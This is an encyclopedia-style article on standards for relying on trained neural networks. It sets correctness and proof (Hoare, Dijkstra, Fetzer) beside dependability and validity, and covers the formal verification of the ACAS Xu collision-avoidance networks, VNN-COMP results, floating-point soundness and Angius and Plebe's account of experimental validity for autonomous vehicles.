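# Validity and Dependability Criteria for Deep-Learning Systems

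## What correctness means for a program, and what a trained network lacks

Validity and dependability criteria for deep-learning systems are standards for deciding when people may rely on a trained neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples, and deep learning uses networks with many layers. Such networks recognise objects in images, write text and code, and steer cars. The traditional standard for ordinary software is correctness. A specification states what a program must do, and the program is correct if it meets its specification on every permitted input. Most trained networks have no specification that covers their whole task, so philosophers, engineers and regulators have proposed other standards, from proofs of single properties to measured failure rates.

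### A sorting program

Suppose a program must sort a list of whole numbers. Its specification requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A programmer writes an implementation that repeatedly finds the smallest number in the list, copies it to the output and deletes it from the list, until the list is empty. By mistake, the deletion step removes every copy of the smallest number. The program correctly sorts 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but given 2, 1, 2, it returns 1, 2. That output is in order but is missing a 2, so this one input is enough to show that the program is incorrect.

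The second clause is easy to forget. Without it, the faulty program would count as correct, and so would a program that always returned an empty list.

Errors can also arise at other points between the customer's wish and the running machine. The philosopher Giuseppe Primiero, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, distinguishes six levels: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and physical execution. A system has functional correctness if it does what the specification requires, procedural correctness if it does what the chosen algorithm was meant to do, and executional correctness if the machine runs the program properly. A physical system is fully correct only if the implementation is correct at every level.

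A program can be correct in one of these senses and incorrect in another. Suppose a routine sorts staff records by age using merge sort, which splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Properly coded, merge sort keeps people of the same age in their original order. If the programmer writes "less than" where the merging step needs "less than or equal to", people of the same age may swap places. The output is still a complete list in order of age, so the routine is functionally correct if its specification asks for nothing more, but it is procedurally incorrect. A memory chip that corrupts a record during the run would cause an executional failure even if the code had no mistakes.

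### Can anyone prove correctness?

The computer scientist Hoare made the classic case for proving programs correct in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He called programming "an exact science" because one can, in principle, deduce every consequence of running a program from its text. His notation P {Q} R means that if condition P holds before program Q runs, condition R holds when Q finishes.

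Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, using whole numbers from zero up. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The claim to prove is that x = r + y × q and r < y when the program ends. The equation holds at the start, when r equals x and q is 0. Each pass reduces r by y and increases y × q by y, so their sum stays the same. The loop stops only when r < y. This argument covers every pair of inputs, but it describes the result only if the program stops, a limit Hoare acknowledged for his method in general. With y = 0, this program never stops.

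De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, rejected the comparison between program proofs and mathematical proofs. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it, generalised it and used it elsewhere. In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. Opinion favoured the American result only after a third group obtained the same answer. They thought nobody would do such work on program proofs because these are long, shallow and dull.

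Their other objection concerns the specification. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other requires an informal step that no proof covers. Real requirements are also untidy. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. A programmer whose verification tool printed "VERIFIED" would know that the program was correct, but not to what extent "it is reliable, dependable, trustworthy, safe".

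The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that deduction can verify algorithms, which are logical structures. He regarded programs as causal models of those structures and argued that deduction cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Both attacks drew replies. *Letter to the Editor*, published in the journal that had carried the 1979 paper, argued that De Millo and colleagues had compared sensible engineering without verification to a picture of verification that only its most naive supporters held. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, offered a short refutation. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", any behaviour satisfies it, so one step of logic proves that a real program on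 real hardware meets it. This challenges Fetzer's wording more than his underlying concern, since nobody buys software to such a specification. Fetzer later protested in an online discussion that he had always allowed for program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

The remaining dispute is mostly about what a proof assumes. Hoare had already written that his method depends on a compiler and hardware that obey the axioms, and that even then confidence is "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing. His example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions all have proofs. Its developers still test code that the proofs assume is correct, configurations the proofs don't cover, timing, how the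 kernel works with other software, and whether the programming interface is what they intended.

De Millo and colleagues were wrong to predict that no real system would ever be "VERIFIED". Their point about the informal step has held up better, and seL4's developers take it into account by testing whether their interface does what they intended.

### What testing can establish

Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", which is the standard statement of testing's limits. He drew this conclusion from the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would multiply almost none of these pairs in its lifetime,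 but its users needed every product to be correct because nobody knew in advance which ones they would need.

The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to the maxim. If a function has few enough possible inputs, such as the 256 values of a single byte, testing them all proves it correct.

For anything larger, Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. He had reached the same conclusion in an August 1969 working paper, *Structured programming*, where he also showed how quickly the chance that a program works falls as it grows. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program works with probability at most about p^N. For 1,000 components at 99.9% each, that is about 37%.

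### How developers train a network

A neural network consists of fairly short, conventional code and a long list of numbers called weights. In a typical layer, the code multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum to the next layer, often after replacing negative sums with zero. An image classifier may have millions of weights, and large language models have many billions. With weights w, the network computes a function f_w(x) of its input x, and changing w changes the function.

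Developers usually start with random weights and a set of examples, each an input xᵢ paired with a wanted output yᵢ, such as a photograph and the label that a person gave it. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the wanted one. Training reduces the average loss over the n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps of the form w ← w − η∇L(w). The gradient ∇L(w) lists how quickly the loss L rises as each weight rises, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

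A network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, starts at w = 0.5 and trains on one example with x = 2 and y = 3. The output is 1 and the squared error is 4. The gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weight moves to 1.3, which raises the output to 2.6 and reduces the squared error to 0.16. Training a real network repeats this update for all the weights at once, generally on small batches of examples, over thousands of steps or more, so nobody chooses the final weights by hand.

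A low training loss may only mean that the weights fit the peculiarities of the training examples. Developers therefore keep some of the data out of training and use it for a held-out test of the finished network. If the network labels 9,500 of 10,000 held-out photographs correctly, its accuracy is 95%, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.4 percentage points either way. This figure estimates how often the network will label new photographs from the same source correctly, provided that nobody used the held-out data to choose between versions of the network. It does not show which photographs the network will mislabel, and it may not hold for photographs from another source. For example, a score on holiday pictures from a photo-sharing site is weak evidence of how well the network will label images from a street camera in winter.

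### The missing specification

Suppose a network must decide whether a photograph shows a bicycle. Engineers can specify the multiplication of weights, the loss function and the update rule, and check the code against those specifications. Even if all the code is correct and the hardware works properly, the network may still answer "no bicycle" to a picture of a bicycle half buried in snow. Anyone looking at the picture can see that the answer is wrong, but the code still meets its specifications, and engineers can't identify a wrong weight because they have no correct values to compare the weights with.

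The obvious specifications for a network that recognizes bicycles do not help much in proving it correct. "Answer yes exactly when the photograph shows a bicycle" states the goal, but a proof would need a condition on the 150,528 numbers that represent the photograph, and nobody has written one. Requiring agreement with the training labels is not enough, because a lookup table that stores the training photographs would satisfy it and be useless on any new picture. Requiring the lowest possible loss concerns the training procedure, and weights that achieve it can still give wrong answers. Agreement with human judges comes closest, and a held-out test checks it on a sample of pictures. But people can judge only one picture at a time, and they will disagree about a child's drawing of a bicycle or a wheel behind a hedge.

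In Primiero's terms, executional correctness still applies to a trained network and procedural correctness still applies to its training code, but functional correctness no longer has a standard to compare behaviour with. Dijkstra's remedy of looking inside also helps little here, even though engineers can print every weight. Hoare's proof worked because he could state what r and q meant at every step of the loop, and nobody can state anything comparable for most of the numbers inside a trained network.

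Ordinary software can also lack a complete specification. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, count the belief that all software should have a specification among the misconceptions of their field, and they note that most conventional components are opaque in practice to the people who use them. De Millo and colleagues made much the same point about compilers, whose specifications fill volumes that no one believes to be complete. But a compiler's specification tends to omit odd cases and interactions, whereas the bicycle classifier lacks a specification of its central task. Engineers can still state and prove selected properties of some networks, as they have for a network version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, though some philosophers conclude that correctness does not apply to deep learning at all.

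### Dependability: faults, errors and failures

Engineers had a broader standard than correctness long before deep learning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Because real systems fail, it adds a second definition that gives a test: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or severe than is acceptable.

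Dependability has five attributes:

- availability, readiness for correct service;
- reliability, continuity of correct service, which engineers often express as the probability of working without failure for a stated time or number of demands under stated conditions;
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system;
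- maintainability, the ability to undergo repair and modification.

Security shares availability and integrity with this list and adds confidentiality.

People decide how much failure is acceptable, and they may revise that decision. The first contract for AAS, a planned American air traffic control system, limited complete outages to 3 seconds a year. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit to 5 minutes.

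In this vocabulary, faults, errors and failures form a chain. A fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. The slip in the sorting program is a fault. It lies dormant as long as every list has distinct numbers. When the list 2, 1, 2 arrives, the fault becomes active and produces an error, a working list with a number missing. If the program delivers that list, it has failed. If the user's screen shows only the smallest number, the error never reaches the user and no failure follows. The chain can also continue into a larger system. When the sorting routine fails inside a payroll system, its failure is a fault for the payroll system.

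Avižienis and colleagues define failure by a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than by its written specification. A service can comply with the specification and still be unacceptable, in which case the fault is in the specification. Dependability can therefore be applied to the bicycle classifier, because people can call its answer to the snowy photograph a failure without a formula for what counts as a bicycle.

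The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether the system has failed, sometimes only after the event, and Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Somebody must also state the conditions of use and how frequent and severe failures can be before they are unacceptable. Finding the fault is harder in a network than in the sorting program. The cause of the wrong answer might be a lack of winter photographs, careless labels or a poor choice of loss function, and engineers may have to retrain the network to find out which.

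### Correct but undependable, incorrect but dependable

A correct program can be undependable if its specification rests on a false assumption about the world. Kang and Shaw cite Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in 1993, killing two people and injuring 56. Investigators traced the accident in part to the software's condition for activating reverse thrust. The designers had assumed that the wheels would be turning above a certain speed when the plane was on the ground, but the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway. Checking the code against a specification that contained this assumption would not have revealed the problem. Kang and Shaw also report a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems.

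The faulty sorting program also illustrates the reverse case. A personnel office that uses it to sort staff numbers, which are all different, will never activate the fault. This depends on the office's operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the system meets in use. Sorting salaries with the same program could activate the fault, because two employees may earn the same amount.

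Hoare returned to the subject 27 years later in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) and conceded that the feared disasters had mostly not happened. By rough estimates, professional programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. Yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines, and an analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers found that only about ten were due to software errors. That count omits deaths that nobody traced to a computer, so it is better evidence of a low rate than of an exact one.

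Part of his explanation compares bugs to two populations of mosquitoes. Some bite at once, so programmers find and swat them, but most hardly ever bite, and users can live with them. He also thought tests were mainly valuable for exposing weak production methods, provided that the team then corrected the methods as well as the bug.

### Three senses of "valid"

Verification checks a system against its specification, by proof or by test. Validation uses evidence to check that a system meets the needs of a stated use. Avižienis and colleagues use "validation" more narrowly, to mean checking the specification itself. The adjective "valid" is used more loosely, and three of its meanings matter for trained networks.

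Suppose a city uses the bicycle classifier with a street camera to count cyclists at a junction, and its planners also have a computer simulation of the traffic there. The simulation is a model, and the junction is its target system, the part of the world whose behaviour it should reproduce. The simulation has model validity for choosing signal timings if its queues are close enough to the real ones for that purpose, but it may still be worthless for predicting accidents.

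To validate the counter, staff might count cyclists by hand for two weeks, including in rain and after dark, and check whether the automatic count stays within the error the planners can tolerate. Success would validate the counter for that junction and use, but a different camera angle would require new evidence.

The classifier's 95% score is supposed to measure its ability to recognise bicycles. But if nearly all the bicycle photographs in the data show roads and few of the others do, a network that had learned only to detect roads would score about as well. The test would then have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

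Models and specifications also differ in what has to change when there is a mismatch, which is how the philosopher Raymond Turner distinguishes them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the simulated queues differ from the real ones, the planners correct the simulation, whereas if the counter misses its required accuracy, they correct the counter. By the same reasoning, if a road detector passes the bicycle test, they need a better test. A trained network can be hard to place in this scheme because it is both a model of how pictures relate to labels in its data and a product in use.

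## Proving chosen properties of a network: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

Engineers who cannot specify a network's whole task can sometimes specify parts of it and prove that the network meets them. Researchers have done this longest with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu advises its own aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. They then trained 45 small networks to replace it, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

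Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It computes a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which of its 45 networks to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

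The table comes close to being a complete specification for these networks, which the bicycle classifier doesn't have. It falls short because it lists advice only for separate points, while the networks accept every value in between and can sometimes outperform the table. Testing also checks only separate points, so gaps remained even after developers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters.

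### Ten properties, 171 checks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties on an early prototype of the networks. Property 3, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Its formal version covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and on an almost exactly opposite heading, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Under those conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The formal version covers infinitely many inputs but excludes an intruder at 1,400 feet, which the English sentence seems to include.

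For each pair of property and network, the Reluplex program searched for an input that violates the property. The property holds for that network if no such input exists.

| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
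| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Expected advice in four specific regions | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
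| Total | 171 | 130 | 36 | 5 |

The 36 refutations had two different causes. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable behaviour that the property wrongly ruled out. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get the same advice again even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real fault in the network, whose output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

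The 130 proofs cover only the advice given in certain regions, so they do not establish that the aircraft will avoid collisions. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that aircraft following the advice stay apart.

### Bounds and case splits

The networks are built from ReLU units. ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit is either active, passing its input on, or inactive. A network with two such units is enough to show how a proof works:

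y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x), for x between 0 and 1.

Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 0. The simplest method pushes intervals through the network. As x runs over [0, 1], 2x − 1 runs over [−1, 1], so the first ReLU gives a value in [0, 1]. The second ReLU also gives a value in [0, 1], so the difference lies in [−1, 1]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The difference could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first term and 0 in the second, and the intervals do not record that both terms use the same x.

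Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 solves this. Below 0.5, the first unit is inactive and y = −x. Above 0.5, both units are active and y = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1. In both halves y ranges over [−0.5, 0], so this is the exact range and the property holds. The split works because it leaves a linear formula in each half. Plain intervals would still fail on the upper half, where they give [−1, 0.5].

Modern verifiers often avoid splits by bounding each unit with straight lines. When z lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2. Substituting z = 2x − 1 turns that line into x, and ReLU(x) is also x here, so y ≤ x − x = 0, which proves the property in one step. ReLU(z) is also never below z/2, which is x − 0.5, so y ≥ (x − 0.5) − x = −0.5, the exact lower bound.

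Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete. Adding case splits can make the method complete but requires more computation, since 300 ReLU units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

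Reluplex reduces computation by delaying splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, by temporarily allowing a unit's input and output to be inconsistent and then repairing them. It splits on a unit only after five repairs. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often made splitting on the others unnecessary. Even so, the 41 proofs of property 1 took almost 110 hours in total.

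### Local robustness

Collision avoidance has rules that engineers can write as inequalities on distances and speeds. Image classifiers mostly do not, so researchers usually verify a property that needs no knowledge of the subject. A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀, with radius ε, if

label(x) = label(x₀) for every x such that |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε for all j.

This means that changing each input number by at most ε never changes the label. If a photograph's colour values from 0 to 255 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius ε of 1/255 allows every value to move by one step. A verifier proves robustness by showing that the original label's score stays at least as high as every other score for all inputs within this radius.

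Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for robustness at five input points, using five radii around each. At three points, they proved the network robust for the largest radius, 0.1. At the other two, the largest radius for which it was robust lay between 0.025 and 0.05. A small radius is not necessarily a fault, because the correct advisory has to change somewhere. They concluded that engineers would have to set an acceptable threshold for each point.

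Local robustness is only a partial specification because it compares the network's answers with one another, not with the correct answers. If the bicycle classifier wrongly answers "no bicycle" for the snowy photograph, it may still be provably robust there, meaning that it gives the same wrong answer for every slightly altered copy. A classifier that always answers "no bicycle" is robust at every input and every radius.

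Researchers partly fix this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier also proves robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network trained for robustness at a radius of 2/255 had 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. A network of the same design trained for 8/255 had 57.19% and 35.49%. Certified accuracy still depends on human labels, and it covers only the neighbourhoods of the labelled test images, so a new photograph of the same bicycle from another angle would lie far outside them.

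### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, seven tools were ranked on 16 regular benchmarks, each a set of related problems, and there were nine more in an extended track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN, whose team is at the University of Illinois, won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track. These are its results on six of the benchmarks:

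| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | The ten properties above | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in between one and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness at radius 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
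| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Robustness at five radii | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for all points in a box around reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu problems have become easy for verification tools. Three tools in the competition settled all 186 problems, each within a limit of 116 seconds. There are more problems than in 2017 because the competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. Reluplex took more than two and a half hours on average for each network on which it proved Property 1. PyRAT, a French tool, needed less than three seconds per network in 2026, on newer hardware.

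A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but left 77 of 200 problems undecided on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's proposers had already reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. The sentence classifiers are also far from language models, because a language model first converts each sentence into numbers and the verifier examines only a tiny network that classifies those numbers.

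The traffic-sign result is a reason not to rely on held-out tests alone. Two of the three classifiers labelled more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in every case it settled.

These proportions don't estimate how often verification would succeed on an ordinary network. Proposers often remove easy cases to keep the competition interesting. For the transformers, they also removed images with known counterexamples, so that benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof. This makes it hard to interpret the result from a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems.

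Verifiers have bugs like any other software. In the regular track, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which finished second, had none. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

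### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can store. In double precision the answer is 1. A proof over the real numbers that the result is at least 1 therefore doesn't hold for the single-precision calculation. The order of operations can also change the result, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

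Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for a network computed with real numbers but unsound for the same network as it runs. Verifying with exact arithmetic does not help unless the deployed network also uses it. This is a concrete example of Fetzer's earlier argument that a proof about an algorithm does not guarantee what a machine will do.

The competition's organisers encountered this problem in 2025, when they found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings, one with no tolerance for rounding and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and two tools swapped places between them. In 2026 the organisers specified a reference environment, and a counterexample counted against another tool's proof only if it violated the property there with no tolerance. They acknowledge that the answer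 in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

The gap matters most when a property holds only narrowly. If the other labels' scores stay well below the highest score, rounding is unlikely to reverse the result, but proving that it won't requires bounds on the rounding errors of the actual hardware and software. Such bounds are easier to obtain with fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as an alternative.

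### Are partial specifications enough?

Partial specifications can be useful because a few properties may cover the failures people fear most. ACAS Xu supports this argument. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated its properties, so these express expert knowledge of what the system must not do. Other benchmarks contain similar rules, such as keeping a controlled drone stable or keeping an estimate of a component's remaining life within a plausible range. Cordeiro and colleagues add that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone, because it concerns inputs that are in no data set. They argue that somebody has to write properties down whether the program is hand-coded or trained.

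Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, are much less hopeful. They argue that machine learning generally lacks the specifications that make ultra-reliable conventional software possible, and that many desired properties have no formal statement. This problem is unrelated to computing power. They also argued that verifiers could handle only small networks or changes to a few inputs. The VGG-16 proofs have weakened that objection, though 18 problems on one network are limited evidence.

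ACAS Xu receives an angle as one of its inputs, so engineers can write "the intruder is straight ahead" as an inequality. To specify that a car's camera system must detect pedestrians, they would have to express "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a condition on pixel values, and they have no such condition for pedestrians or bicycles. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a specification should cover the inputs a network will actually meet, but that in most cases these have no precise mathematical definition, so researchers substitute small regions around the training examples. Similarly, the competition's object-detection benchmark requires a simplified detector to keep finding an object after slight changes to a particular image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but the benchmark does not cover pedestrians in new scenes.

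For image-based detection, Bensalem and colleagues suggest specifying a maximum error rate and supporting it with statistical guarantees. This replaces a claim about every input with a claim about how often the system fails. It suits a requirement like pedestrian detection, but it gives up the appeal of the ACAS Xu proofs, which leave no exceptions inside the stated region.

Another approach is to verify a network together with a second network that generates its input images. In one of the 2026 benchmarks, a generator network produces a camera image of a vehicle at a stated distance, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs, the distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and checks that the estimate stays close to the stated distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one undecided.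 This approach lets engineers state a requirement about vehicles without writing a condition on pixels, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Whether those images resemble what a real camera would record is a question of model validity that requires evidence from outside the proof.

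## Experimental validity in place of correctness: Angius and Plebe on autonomous vehicles

Angius and Plebe (2023), of the University of Messina, argue in *From Coding To Curing* that nobody can judge a trained deep-learning network correct or incorrect. They think people should instead evaluate its "experimental computational validity", meaning how well it matches the world, as in the question about generated camera images.

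### Changing behaviour by changing the data

Angius and Plebe use autonomous vehicles as their case study. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector overlooks people carrying umbrellas. If programmers had written the detector by hand, they would look for the rule responsible and rewrite it. If the detector is a trained network, developers collect pictures of people with umbrellas, label them, add them to the training data and retrain the network. Angius and Plebe call the older practice coding and the newer one "curing", which means managing the data that a network receives during training. Engineers usually call it data curation.

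Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described the same change as a move to "Software 2.0". *Data ex machina* (Boykis, 2017) recounts that traditional programmers wrote explicit instructions. Developers of a network instead set constraints on the program they want, such as a dataset of inputs and outputs, and use computing power to search for a program that fits.

Tesla's camera-based perception network shows how much labour it can take to build a dataset. About 20 people focused on this for four months. After initial training, the company ran the network in customers' cars in shadow mode, where it did not affect the controls. The team compared its output with that of the older system, used predefined triggers to find inaccuracies, and retrained the network, repeating the cycle seven times. The resulting dataset contained a million ten-second videos and six billion labelled objects.

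Much of data curation is deciding what to leave out. According to *An Analysis of Data Curation Techniques throughout the Perception Development Pipeline* (2023), driving data often arrive at more than a gigabyte per second, and a fleet of a few dozen test vehicles can generate hundreds of petabytes a year.

### The argument

Angius and Plebe's reasoning has four steps:

1. What a trained model does depends much more on how developers curate the data than on the model's algorithms.
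2. Those algorithms, unlike the ones in conventional software, do not comply with a specification that somebody requested.
3. A trained model is therefore not an implementation, by any available definition that follows an intentional theory of function.
4. Without an implementation there is nothing to call correct, so the model can only be experimentally valid or invalid.

Unlike merge sort, which programmers choose specifically to sort data, a neural network's algorithms are not tied to a particular task. The same layers and update rule could learn to detect pedestrians, tumours or cracks in concrete, depending on the training images.

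In an intentional theory, an artefact's function is whatever its designer or user intends it to do. The rival causal theory defines the function as what the artefact is physically able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them using a phone app that should block call centres but starts blocking the owner's friends. The app is malfunctioning according to the intentional theory, but according to the causal theory it has only gained a new function.

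The encyclopedia entry, which Angius co-wrote, also sets out three definitions of implementation. William Rapaport defines it as the interpretation of an abstract description in some medium, as when a program expresses an algorithm in Python. Raymond Turner defines it as the relation between an artefact and the specification that governs it. Giuseppe Primiero counts anything that realises a higher level of abstraction as an implementation, so a program implements an algorithm and, through it, a specification. All three definitions require a more abstract description that the implementation must match, but a pedestrian detector has no such description of pedestrians above the level of its weights.

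A trained model has a description of its architecture, which the running network implements. The claim that a trained model implements nothing is therefore plausible only with respect to its task, such as finding pedestrians.

### The criterion

The philosopher Chiara Manganini quotes the definitions on which the criterion rests. As Manganini, in *Bias and Miscomputation*, presents it, a simulation is experimentally valid when its computational model is usable, its mathematical model is fit for purpose, and an isomorphism links the two. The terms have these meanings:

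- A mathematical model is fit for purpose when it can represent "some of the requested variables and inferential properties of the represented system".
- A computational model is usable when it allows people to carry out the experimental analysis they want and to construct a mathematical model that is fit for purpose.
- An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure: each state of one model pairs with exactly one state of the other, and the changes between states match.

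For a traffic simulation, the target system is the junction, the mathematical model is a set of equations for how cars follow one another, and the computational model is the program that solves them. Scientists normally write the equations first, but the definition of "usable" also allows the mathematical model to emerge from work with the computational one. This order suits neural networks because developers don't write equations for pedestrians before training.

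For a pedestrian detector, the target system is the street in front of the car, as the car's camera records it. The requested variables might be whether a pedestrian is present and, if so, in which direction and how far away. An inferential property is a conclusion that people can draw from the model and that also holds in the street. For example, if the detector's distance estimate falls from one frame to the next, the pedestrian and the car are getting closer.

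The purpose might be emergency braking in town at up to 50 km/h. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h, it travels about 7 metres before the brakes act and another 14 before it stops, so the system has to detect a pedestrian from at least 21 metres away.

Engineers could try to show that the detector is invalid by pulling a dummy in dark clothing from behind a parked van at dusk and measuring its true distance with a laser. If the detector repeatedly fails to report a visible dummy until the dummy is 15 metres away, it is invalid for this purpose, though it may still be valid for counting people at a crossing. Success with unobstructed dummies at noon would be weak evidence of validity, because even a poor detector would probably pass.

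### Which mathematical model?

The philosophical literature gives some support for treating a network as a model of a target. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that trained networks represent their targets as highly idealised models. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the target by stable principles and supports reliable prediction. He thinks current networks often achieve such understanding, though it is "symbolically misaligned" with the target and only weakly unified.

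These accounts make the isomorphism hard to satisfy in an informative way. The following objection is not taken from the published replies. If the mathematical model is the function that the trained network computes, the network matches it automatically, and the isomorphism adds nothing to the experiments on the street. If it is an independent model of streets and pedestrians, a highly idealised and misaligned network is unlikely to match it exactly. Manganini reports a similar complaint about scientific models in general, that isomorphism requires too perfect a match, and develops weaker, probabilistic relations for machine learning.

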